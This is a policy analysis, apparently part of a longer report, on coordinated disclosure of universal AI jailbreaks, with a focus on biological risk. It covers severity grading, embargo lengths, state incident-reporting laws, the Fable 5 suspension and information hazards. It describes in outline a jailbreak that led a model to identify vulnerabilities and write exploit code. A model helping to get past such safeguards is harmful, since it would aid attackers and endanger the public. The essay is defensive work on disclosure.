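If the capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level, which the grader can raise but not lower. The grader might raise it, for example, because the developer has no prospect of a fix.

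The baseline for capability gain moves over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This scoring works less well for biology. Defenders can patch a software flaw once it is public, so a lower score usually reflects a lower risk. If hazardous biological guidance leaked, the score of a jailbreak that produced it would also fall, because the jailbreak would add less to what attackers could already find. But the leak would have increased the danger to the public. A biological scale would have to measure the harm the guidance could do separately from how much the model adds.

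The draft's rule on discoverability is also awkward for confidential reports. A technique that is easy to find gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. A jailbreak can be both easy to find and kept confidential. Ease of discovery should count for more than confidentiality, since other people may find the jailbreak regardless of what the reporter does.

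In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a different scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*. Two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, would grade jailbreaks by how widely they work, how dangerous the content is, how many people could reproduce them, and whether they survive a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent. CNAS was responding to the dispute over Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic had called the reported jailbreak potentially narrow while officials treated it as serious enough to restrict the model.

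The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, followed in November with a rating system modelled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

Anthropic's draft covers only cyber risks, and in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for developers to extend this work to other catastrophic risks. They suggest basing rubrics on standards such as SecureBio's BioTIER. That would help graders judge how dangerous an answer is, but BioTIER classifies questions and doesn't measure how broad a jailbreak is or how easy it is to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule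 the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

### Passing a report between developers

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, warn one another privately. The agreement doesn't cover companies outside the Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a warning to one member reaches the rest.

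*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed in October 2026 for critical flaws in widely used software. The people who maintain the software confirm the flaw and prepare a fix, then give some affected organisations a head start. Governments come next, followed by a wider circle of companies, and publication follows the patch. The maintainers decide who hears early, based on each organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret, and each recipient gets only the details its job requires.

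Information about a biological jailbreak could be shared in similar circles. The developers need the prompt, a company that hosts one of the models may need only a description of what to block, and very few people need to see the models' answers. But OpenAI's plan relies on maintainers to decide who receives what, and no one has that role for five competing models.

### The proposed clearinghouse

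Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take it on. It would have four functions:

1. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking their identities and having them sign suitably narrow NDAs.
2. It would grade every report on one scale, written with the developers' help, and ask outside specialists to check the most serious answers.
3. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo and help developers share fixes.
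4. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish under their own names, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

Others had proposed parts of this. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone affected. CNAS would give government agencies much of the same work. The US government also has Gold Eagle, a coordination programme for software vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

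The clearinghouse would be expensive. It would need permanent staff, secure computers and biologists who could judge the answers, which together might cost more than the bounties. The flood of AI-written reports would also move to the clearinghouse, where a backlog could delay every developer at once.

Trust is a harder problem, because developers would fund the rewards for findings that embarrass them, and a company that disliked its grades could leave. If governments paid instead, some researchers might worry about giving officials evidence of their own violations of a company's rules. A mixed board and published statistics would help, but a voluntary clearinghouse would still have little power over a developer that ignored its messages.

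A clearinghouse would also concentrate dangerous material. It could hold working jailbreaks for most leading models, along with shared datasets for training their filters. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI stores no reports. Reports can also leak under the present arrangement, since a researcher who emails five companies leaves copies in at least six mailboxes, but a thief would have to break into each mailbox separately.

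The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by storing only the facts it needs, which are who reported a flaw, which models it affects, when each developer heard about it and what grade it received. Specialists could read the dangerous answers on the developer's systems without taking copies. The clearinghouse would then have to leave the shared datasets to someone else, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

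### How long the secrecy lasts

Published time limits differ widely, and most of them don't cover an outsider's report of a jailbreak.

| Policy | What it covers | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities reported to it | 45 days, with exceptions |
| Project Zero | Software bugs it finds | 90 days; 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic, for other organisations' software | Software bugs it finds | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for serious bugs and 45 for the rest |
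| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks | Generally up to 60 days |
| Transluce | Behavioural flaws | Case by case |
| EU code of practice | Findings by accepted evaluators | Up to 30 working days, with an exception for systemic risk |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties | Universal jailbreaks in biology | No end date announced |

Anthropic's policy has some shorter limits. From January, if a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. If attackers are already using a bug, the limit is seven days.

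Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is unusual in having a time limit that covers jailbreaks, set at 60 days. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) is meant to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy, but Transluce chose the 60-day limit itself.

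Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon do real harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. It tells the developer first and may also warn other developers whose systems could share the flaw. It will keep the flaw secret for longer than 60 days only if both sides agree and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix it.

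Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation and poor responses to users in distress. One reason is that keeping these flaws secret may do more harm than good. For example, if a chatbot handles suicidal users badly, publishing this helps people choose a safer product and gives attackers almost no useful information.

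A universal jailbreak for biology is hard to classify under this division. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition requires a feasible fix, which some jailbreaks may lack. Under either classification, Transluce can withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, such as instructions for producing dangerous biological material.

Transluce also reserves the right to give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers who want early warnings a reason to adopt a safe harbour. For a serious biological jailbreak, though, withholding the warning would harm the public as well as the company.

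### Why AI shortens embargoes

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. According to Anthropic, the old 90-day limit was based on the assumptions that fixes were written at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Models can now help write the fixes, and increasingly, if one model can find a bug, another can too. Anthropic reports that such rediscoveries are becoming more common but gives no figures. In one recent case, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in the web language PHP, and another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently.

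If the chance that someone else finds a flaw on any given day is *p*, the chance that it happens within *T* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With a daily chance of 0.1%, there is about a 9% chance that someone else finds the flaw during a 90-day embargo. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, that risk rises to about 60%, and cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers it to 26%. These daily rates are invented, and nobody has published good estimates for jailbreaks.

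The rate probably varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, far below its estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can cheaply replace a jailbreak on a model with weak safeguards, so keeping a particular jailbreak secret does little to protect that model's users. Secrecy matters more for models with stronger safeguards, where an equivalent jailbreak may be hard to find.

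Shorter embargoes also help less with jailbreaks than with software bugs. When a software bug becomes public, users can install a patch or turn off the affected feature. Users of a hosted AI model can't repair it, so publishing a working prompt before the developer acts helps almost nobody but attackers. A short deadline is useful mainly because it pressures the developer, and announcing that the flaw exists, without the prompt, may create enough pressure.

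*Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), published by the software company Red Hat, argues against letting AI's speed set the pace of disclosure, which still needs a process based on people and trust. OpenAI has left the length of disclosure periods open and asked maintainers, researchers and operators what it should be.

### When there is no complete fix

CNAS explains that a jailbreak may never have a complete fix because a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no model draws that line perfectly. Defences can still become very strong. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours testing a new set without finding a universal jailbreak. But new attack methods appeared the next month, and in April AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in another company's model, GPT-5.5.

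Jailbreaks are therefore not well suited to either a fixed deadline or an embargo that ends with the repair. When software is slow to repair, Anthropic agrees on a timetable with the vendor. That works when both sides can tell that the repair is finished, which is harder with a jailbreak.

When Transluce reports a flaw, it may hold back some of the attack prompts so that it can later check whether the developer has solved the wider problem or only blocked the examples it received. A tester and a developer could use this check to decide when to end the embargo on the prompt, by agreeing at the start on the share of held-back variants that the repair must stop. They would set a separate, fixed date for announcing that the flaw existed. The drawback is that the developer has fewer examples to learn from at first. The tester would also need permission to try the attack again, and therefore a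 technical safe harbour.

### Publication and credit

Nine of the twelve systems in the *FLARE-AI* study offer some route to publication. Public credit may be an unpaid researcher's only reward, and it is easy to lose. An NDA can forbid publication, an anonymous reporter can't easily claim the work later, and two people may find the same flaw. A coordinator that recorded when each report arrived could at least establish who reported the flaw first.

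Poor rewards also create security risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Other finders may publish out of frustration or to force a quick fix.

### The invented case as a timeline

Suppose the researcher's prompt works on models from five companies, A to E, and the researcher has signed no NDA. The researcher isn't bound by any of the policies above, but can use dates from several of them.

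| Date in 2027 | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January (day 0) | The researcher stops testing and sends each company a short notice with its own session identifier, but no prompt or answers | The notice disappears into a crowded inbox |
| 14 January (day 3) | A, B and C open secure channels and receive the prompt; A and B confirm the flaw from their logs | C has updated its model and can't reproduce the problem |
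| 26 January (day 15) | D and E have sent only automated replies, so the researcher asks CERT/CC to contact them | CERT/CC decides that the case falls outside its work |
| 3 February (day 23) | A grades the jailbreak as critical and B as minor | Without a shared scale, nobody can overrule B |
| 10 February (day 30) | A has blocked the prompt and its close variants; B has blocked only the exact wording | Publishing the prompt now would help attackers against the other companies' models |
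| 20 February (day 40) | A stranger posts a similar prompt on X, and the researcher alerts all five companies that day | E still doesn't answer |
| 27 February (day 47) | Seven days after the post, the researcher announces that the flaw exists, without the prompt or answers | Naming E could direct attackers to an unprotected model |

Without the post on X, the researcher could have waited until 12 March, the 60th day, to announce the flaw. The post makes that delay hard to justify, because attackers may already be using the prompt while the companies' customers don't know about it. The post still doesn't justify releasing the biological answers.

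The hardest decision on 27 February is whether to name E. E's customers have a strong interest in knowing, and publicity may be the only way to get E to respond. But E's model is still vulnerable, and the harm from a biological attack wouldn't be limited to E's customers. The researcher should first try a government body that can reach E's management, and leave E's name out of the announcement in the meantime.

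## What follows when a report reaches a government or a court

California and New York require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, but a jailbreak that has hurt nobody doesn't count as one. Even so, a report of one narrow jailbreak in June 2026 led the US government to force Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. A written warning can also help a victim win a lawsuit years later.

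### The duty to report incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

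- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

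A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Giving expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed ways a model could do this. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

An outsider's report of a jailbreak fits none of the four. The first three require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a person getting past the safeguards. The researcher in the invented case could therefore warn five companies about a universal biological jailbreak, and none of them would have to tell California.

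New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same four categories. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a 24-hour warning to the police doesn't replace the 72-hour report.

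New York nearly went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature, also covered the critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biology would arguably have qualified. The governor signed that version in December 2025, but in March 2026 she signed a much narrower replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

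| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 version | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Replaced before enforcement began | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Would a jailbreak report alone trigger it? | No | Arguably, if serious enough | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

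Testers have found universal jailbreaks in many leading models, so the 2025 version could have produced a steady stream of urgent notices. The narrower definition avoids this, but it means officials will learn of most dangerous flaws only if a company volunteers them or somebody gets hurt. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so it could require reports of the most serious jailbreaks without waiting for the legislature.

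Both states' laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company would struggle to claim that exception if it had confirmed a universal biological jailbreak and then announced that its safeguards reliably blocked dangerous biological requests. The researcher's report would help to show what the company knew at the time. However, only the state attorney general can sue, and the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

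### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

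Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources.

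The sources disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone that night.

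The order rested on export-control law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it inform a company that particular exports need a licence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this law fits the order poorly. The second provision concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. Users who send a prompt and read the answer also never see the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has exported any technology to them. The department's export-control chief later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

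Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Semafor reported, according to Fortune (2026), that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't say what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Anthropic's tests are the most specific evidence on either side, although the company had an interest in the result.

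Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, which neither state law requires.

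### What reporters and companies can learn from it

Amazon's report triggered the order but wasn't its only cause. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, and Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. An email from an unknown researcher would hardly have had the same effect as a call from Amazon's chief executive.

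The episode shows why a report should explain how much the jailbreak adds to what weaker models can already do. Officials had about a day to judge the finding, the industry had no shared severity scale yet, and much of the later argument was about this question. A cyber researcher can check this before reporting by trying the task on a few older models. In biology, the same check would mean collecting more hazardous answers, so the researcher should leave it to the company or a government laboratory.

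Companies have reason to act on a report even when they think it is trivial. If the government's source is right, Anthropic might have avoided the suspension by temporarily blocking Amazon's technique. If Anthropic had told officials about the report first and included the comparison tests, they would also have had more than Amazon's version to judge by.

The suspension may also have made companies warier of outside testing. If one narrow jailbreak can get a product taken off the market, a company has more reason to prefer testers who have signed an NDA. Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks is an exception. The order also obstructed testing. AISI had helped to test Fable before release, but its British staff would have needed a licence under the order to check the repair.

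### Is it safer for a company not to know?

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A dated email describing the danger helps show the lack of care. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this is one reason companies leave jailbreak reports unanswered.

Under a rule of thumb that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose updating a filter costs $200,000 and the harm it might prevent would cost $10 billion. If the company reasonably puts the chance of that harm at one in a million, the expected loss is $10,000 and it can skip the update. If a credible report raises the chance to one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $1 million and skipping the update looks negligent.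 These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a report creates extra liability mainly for a company that doesn't act on it.

Refusing to read the report gives a company little protection. The researcher keeps a copy, and even an automatic reply shows that the email arrived. Courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about, and a jury may award punitive damages if it learns that managers deliberately avoided warnings. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. The evidence showed that Ford's managers had known about the danger and could have fixed it cheaply.

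The Ford case also shows why companies fear records, because the plaintiffs relied on Ford's own crash tests and documents. Since a company can control what its staff write down but not what outsiders send, fear of liability seems likelier to make staff reply vaguely and leave severity assessments unrecorded than to make them leave emails unread.

Both incentives are probably weaker for jailbreaks than for cars. The victim of a biological attack would have to prove that the model's answers contributed to it, even though the attacker committed a crime and may have had other sources. The temptation to stay ignorant is strongest when a fix would be expensive or incomplete, as fixes for jailbreaks often are.

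The state reporting laws do little to change these incentives. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests but don't stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's copy in a lawsuit. Both also preserve developers' other legal duties, so a company that met every reporting deadline could still be negligent.

Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, to limit developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI. As introduced, it would have protected developers that published safety reports, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified in support of the bill in April 2026. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, which its spokesperson called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

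Anthropic's description was exaggerated, because a developer that ignored a credible warning about a biological jailbreak could well be reckless and lose the protection. But the bill would have protected a developer that read the warning and handled it carelessly, for example by grading the jailbreak as minor without consulting a biologist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the dispute as proof that developers worry about liability. It is good evidence of that worry, but it doesn't show that any developer has ignored a report because of it.

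### How aviation and cybersecurity protect reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A United crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning never reached TWA. The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings.

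Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported the violation within ten days, as long as it was inadvertent and the person has a clean recent record.

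Researchers who test AI would benefit from a recipient with no power to punish them or order a model offline, and from the ten-day limit, which rewards prompt reports. But people who test for jailbreaks break the rules on purpose, so protection under an AI scheme would have to depend on whether they acted in good faith, not on whether the violation was inadvertent. Removing names would also harm the public more than it does in aviation, because customers need to know which developer's model has the flaw, while pilots can still learn from an anonymous account of a confusing approach.

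The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats or vulnerabilities under its rules. The Act also exempts the information from public-records requests, gives companies that share with one another some protection from antitrust claims, and restricts how regulators can use what they receive. It doesn't require anyone to act on a warning. Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025 and revived it that November for less than three months, so such protection can be unreliable.

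The Act's antitrust protection would work well for AI, since rival developers need to warn each other about jailbreaks that affect their models. The Act probably doesn't cover a biological jailbreak, because it concerns threats to computer systems and the information on them. Its limits on regulators would be harmful if legislators copied them for AI, because a developer could report a dangerous flaw, leave it unrepaired and face no penalty based on its own report.

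A narrower rule could protect only what the company writes in response to a report. Courts would not treat a quick acknowledgement or an honest severity assessment as an admission of fault, but a victim could still use the researcher's original report to prove that the company knew. The company would lose this protection if it failed to act within a set time. Regulators would also publish how many confirmed reports each developer had and how long its repairs took. The annual summaries that California will begin in 2027 and New York in 2028 won't let readers compare developers this way, because both laws require anonymised, aggregated information.

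### Which government bodies an outsider can reach

| Body | What it handles | Can an outsider report to it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Yes, through a confidential online portal |
| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Yes; the law requires a channel for the public |
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Tests of models and safeguards, largely by agreement with developers | By ordinary contact; it doesn't appear to have a public form for jailbreaks |
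| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing; it can't order a company to change a model | By ordinary contact, with the same limitation |
| CISA | Software vulnerabilities | Yes, but a jailbreak may fall outside its work |
| FBI | Evidence that someone is planning an attack | Yes |

California's portal is the clearest formal route. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites members of the public to submit incidents there. But the office is required to review developers' reports but not the public's, and New York's law has the same rule. A jailbreak that has caused no harm also falls outside the legal definition of an incident, which gives officials another reason to set the report aside.

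Company E in the invented timeline never answered. If E is American, CAISI is probably the best first choice, because it has experts who can test safeguards and already works with leading developers. AISI has similar expertise but no regulatory powers, so it may suit a researcher who wants technical help without starting an enforcement case. In either case, the researcher's first message should include the model's name, the kind of risk and the dates of earlier warnings. The researcher should also use it to request a secure channel before sending the prompt.

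The researcher can expect little legal protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation for making reports. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, even for employees. The researcher also can't control what officials do next. CAISI is part of the department that issued the Fable order, and Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether Jassy had expected his warning to lead to export controls.

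## How much of a dangerous biological finding to publish

After warning the companies and a government body, the researcher in the invented case still has to decide what to tell the public. The jailbreak's existence and the companies' response are worth publishing. The method should go only to people who can act on it, and the models' biological answers should stay secret. The usual argument for publishing flaws comes from software security, and it weakens as fixes become slower and harder to distribute.

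### The argument for disclosure

The argument has four premises:

1. Defenders can fix the flaw once they know about it.
2. The fix reaches everyone who is exposed.
3. Attackers would find the flaw anyway.
4. Defenders can get what they need without giving attackers what they need.

Publishing helps defenders if a fix exists and spreads. It does little harm if either attackers would find the flaw anyway or the publisher can leave out the part they need.

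In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its text model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and both the company and its critics argued in terms borrowed from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined how well those terms suit AI research. They tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publication would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They were writing about methods and trained models, but most of the factors they weigh also apply to jailbreaks.

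| Premise | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Model with downloadable weights | Biological weakness with no quick remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders can fix it | Usually, often within weeks | Often only in part | Only in the next release | Not soon, and perhaps never |
| The fix reaches everyone | Mostly, through automatic updates | Yes, because the developer runs the model | No, since old copies keep the flaw | Slowly, because people need drugs or vaccines |
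| Attackers would find it anyway | Often | Depends on the strength of the safeguards | Very likely, since they can test their own copy without limit | Varies; few people have the expertise |
| Defenders' needs are separable | Largely, though attackers can study the patch | Largely, since only the developer needs the prompt | Partly | Often not, since the same data can serve a vaccine or a weapon |

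A universal biological jailbreak belongs in two of these columns, because the prompt exposes a flaw in a hosted model and the answers may describe a biological weakness. The argument can therefore justify publishing something about the jailbreak without justifying the release of the answers.

A fix also does little good if it is too expensive to install. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a 2003 paper by Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, on deriving a building's master key from an ordinary one. Blaze acknowledged that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Developers of downloadable models face a similar problem, because they can't recall the copies people already have.

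### Would attackers find it anyway?

Publication makes the most difference to people who could use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people want to do harm. Five could make the finding alone, 15 could use it only if it were published, and 80 couldn't use it even then. Publication would raise the number who can use it from 5 to 20, or to 50 if an AI model could help 30 of the 80 apply the paper. Advice based on the skills of past attackers can therefore go out of date.

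Defenders might also have made the discovery without the paper. If a jailbreak is easy to find, the developer may already know about it, in which case publishing it does less good as well as less harm. But AISI's tests have shown that developers miss some jailbreaks.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. They reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because a rival will soon publish the same result. Their rule is good for setting norms but less useful once someone has published, because withholding the information no longer keeps it secret.

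### Separating what defenders need from what attackers need

Removing the technical details from a paper may not make it safe. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can create risk. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, is a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard if a capable person could work out the rest. Even well-known facts can be an attention hazard, because an attacker has many options and a publication can point to the most promising ones.

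According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, also drew on methods from scientific journals, according to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND. The group built a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack it intended.

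Some dangerous knowledge is easy to leave out because defenders have no use for it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Details of medical research are harder to leave out, because someone developing an antitoxin may need the same genetic sequence as someone who wants to make the toxin.

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. A disclosure also needs more justification when its worst plausible outcome is more severe. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the worst case was a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues would want a stronger reason for publishing that result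 than for publishing details of a new toxin, which might help terrorists but probably couldn't cause a global catastrophe. Some experts thought publishing the mousepox result was justified, because the paper showed that a vaccine alone wasn't enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) applies similar reasoning to tests of what AI models can do in biology. The Forum wrote it for organisations that report on planned evaluations, not for outsiders who happen to find a jailbreak, but it covers vulnerabilities found in those evaluations. An asterisk marks information whose tier may depend on the result.

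| Tier | Who may receive it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1: public disclosure | Everyone | Research question; scientific domain; evaluation methods in outline; full methods for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings in outline\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2: trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed evaluation methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; model enhancements in outline\* |
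| 3: private disclosure | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

A threat model describes who might attack and how. If the threat is severe enough, the Forum would keep the full version mostly private, even from trusted networks. Model enhancements are techniques that improve a model's performance, such as further training or software that lets it use tools. Many experts wanted evaluators to publish these, but the Forum found too little agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggests publishing less revealing facts instead, such as how many hours the testers spent.

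The Forum would allow a specific vulnerability to be shared more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. That is about four times the 90 days customary for software, and "more widely" need not mean publicly. A time limit puts some pressure on the developer, but if it expires before there is a fix, sharing could expose a model that is still vulnerable. Lewis and colleagues warn that biological information can become more hazardous as techniques get cheaper. The end of the period should therefore lead to a fresh review rather than automatic release.

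### When silence reveals the finding

The tier can depend on the result because the same fact may be harmless for one model and useful to attackers for another. For example, evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but the Forum would leave a model's name out of the public report if the model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Elsewhere, the Forum recommends naming any model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger. These recommendations conflict for a jailbroken model that people are already using, and withholding the name is safer while the model is being repaired.

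Another problem with a result-dependent rule is that readers can draw conclusions from what is missing. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

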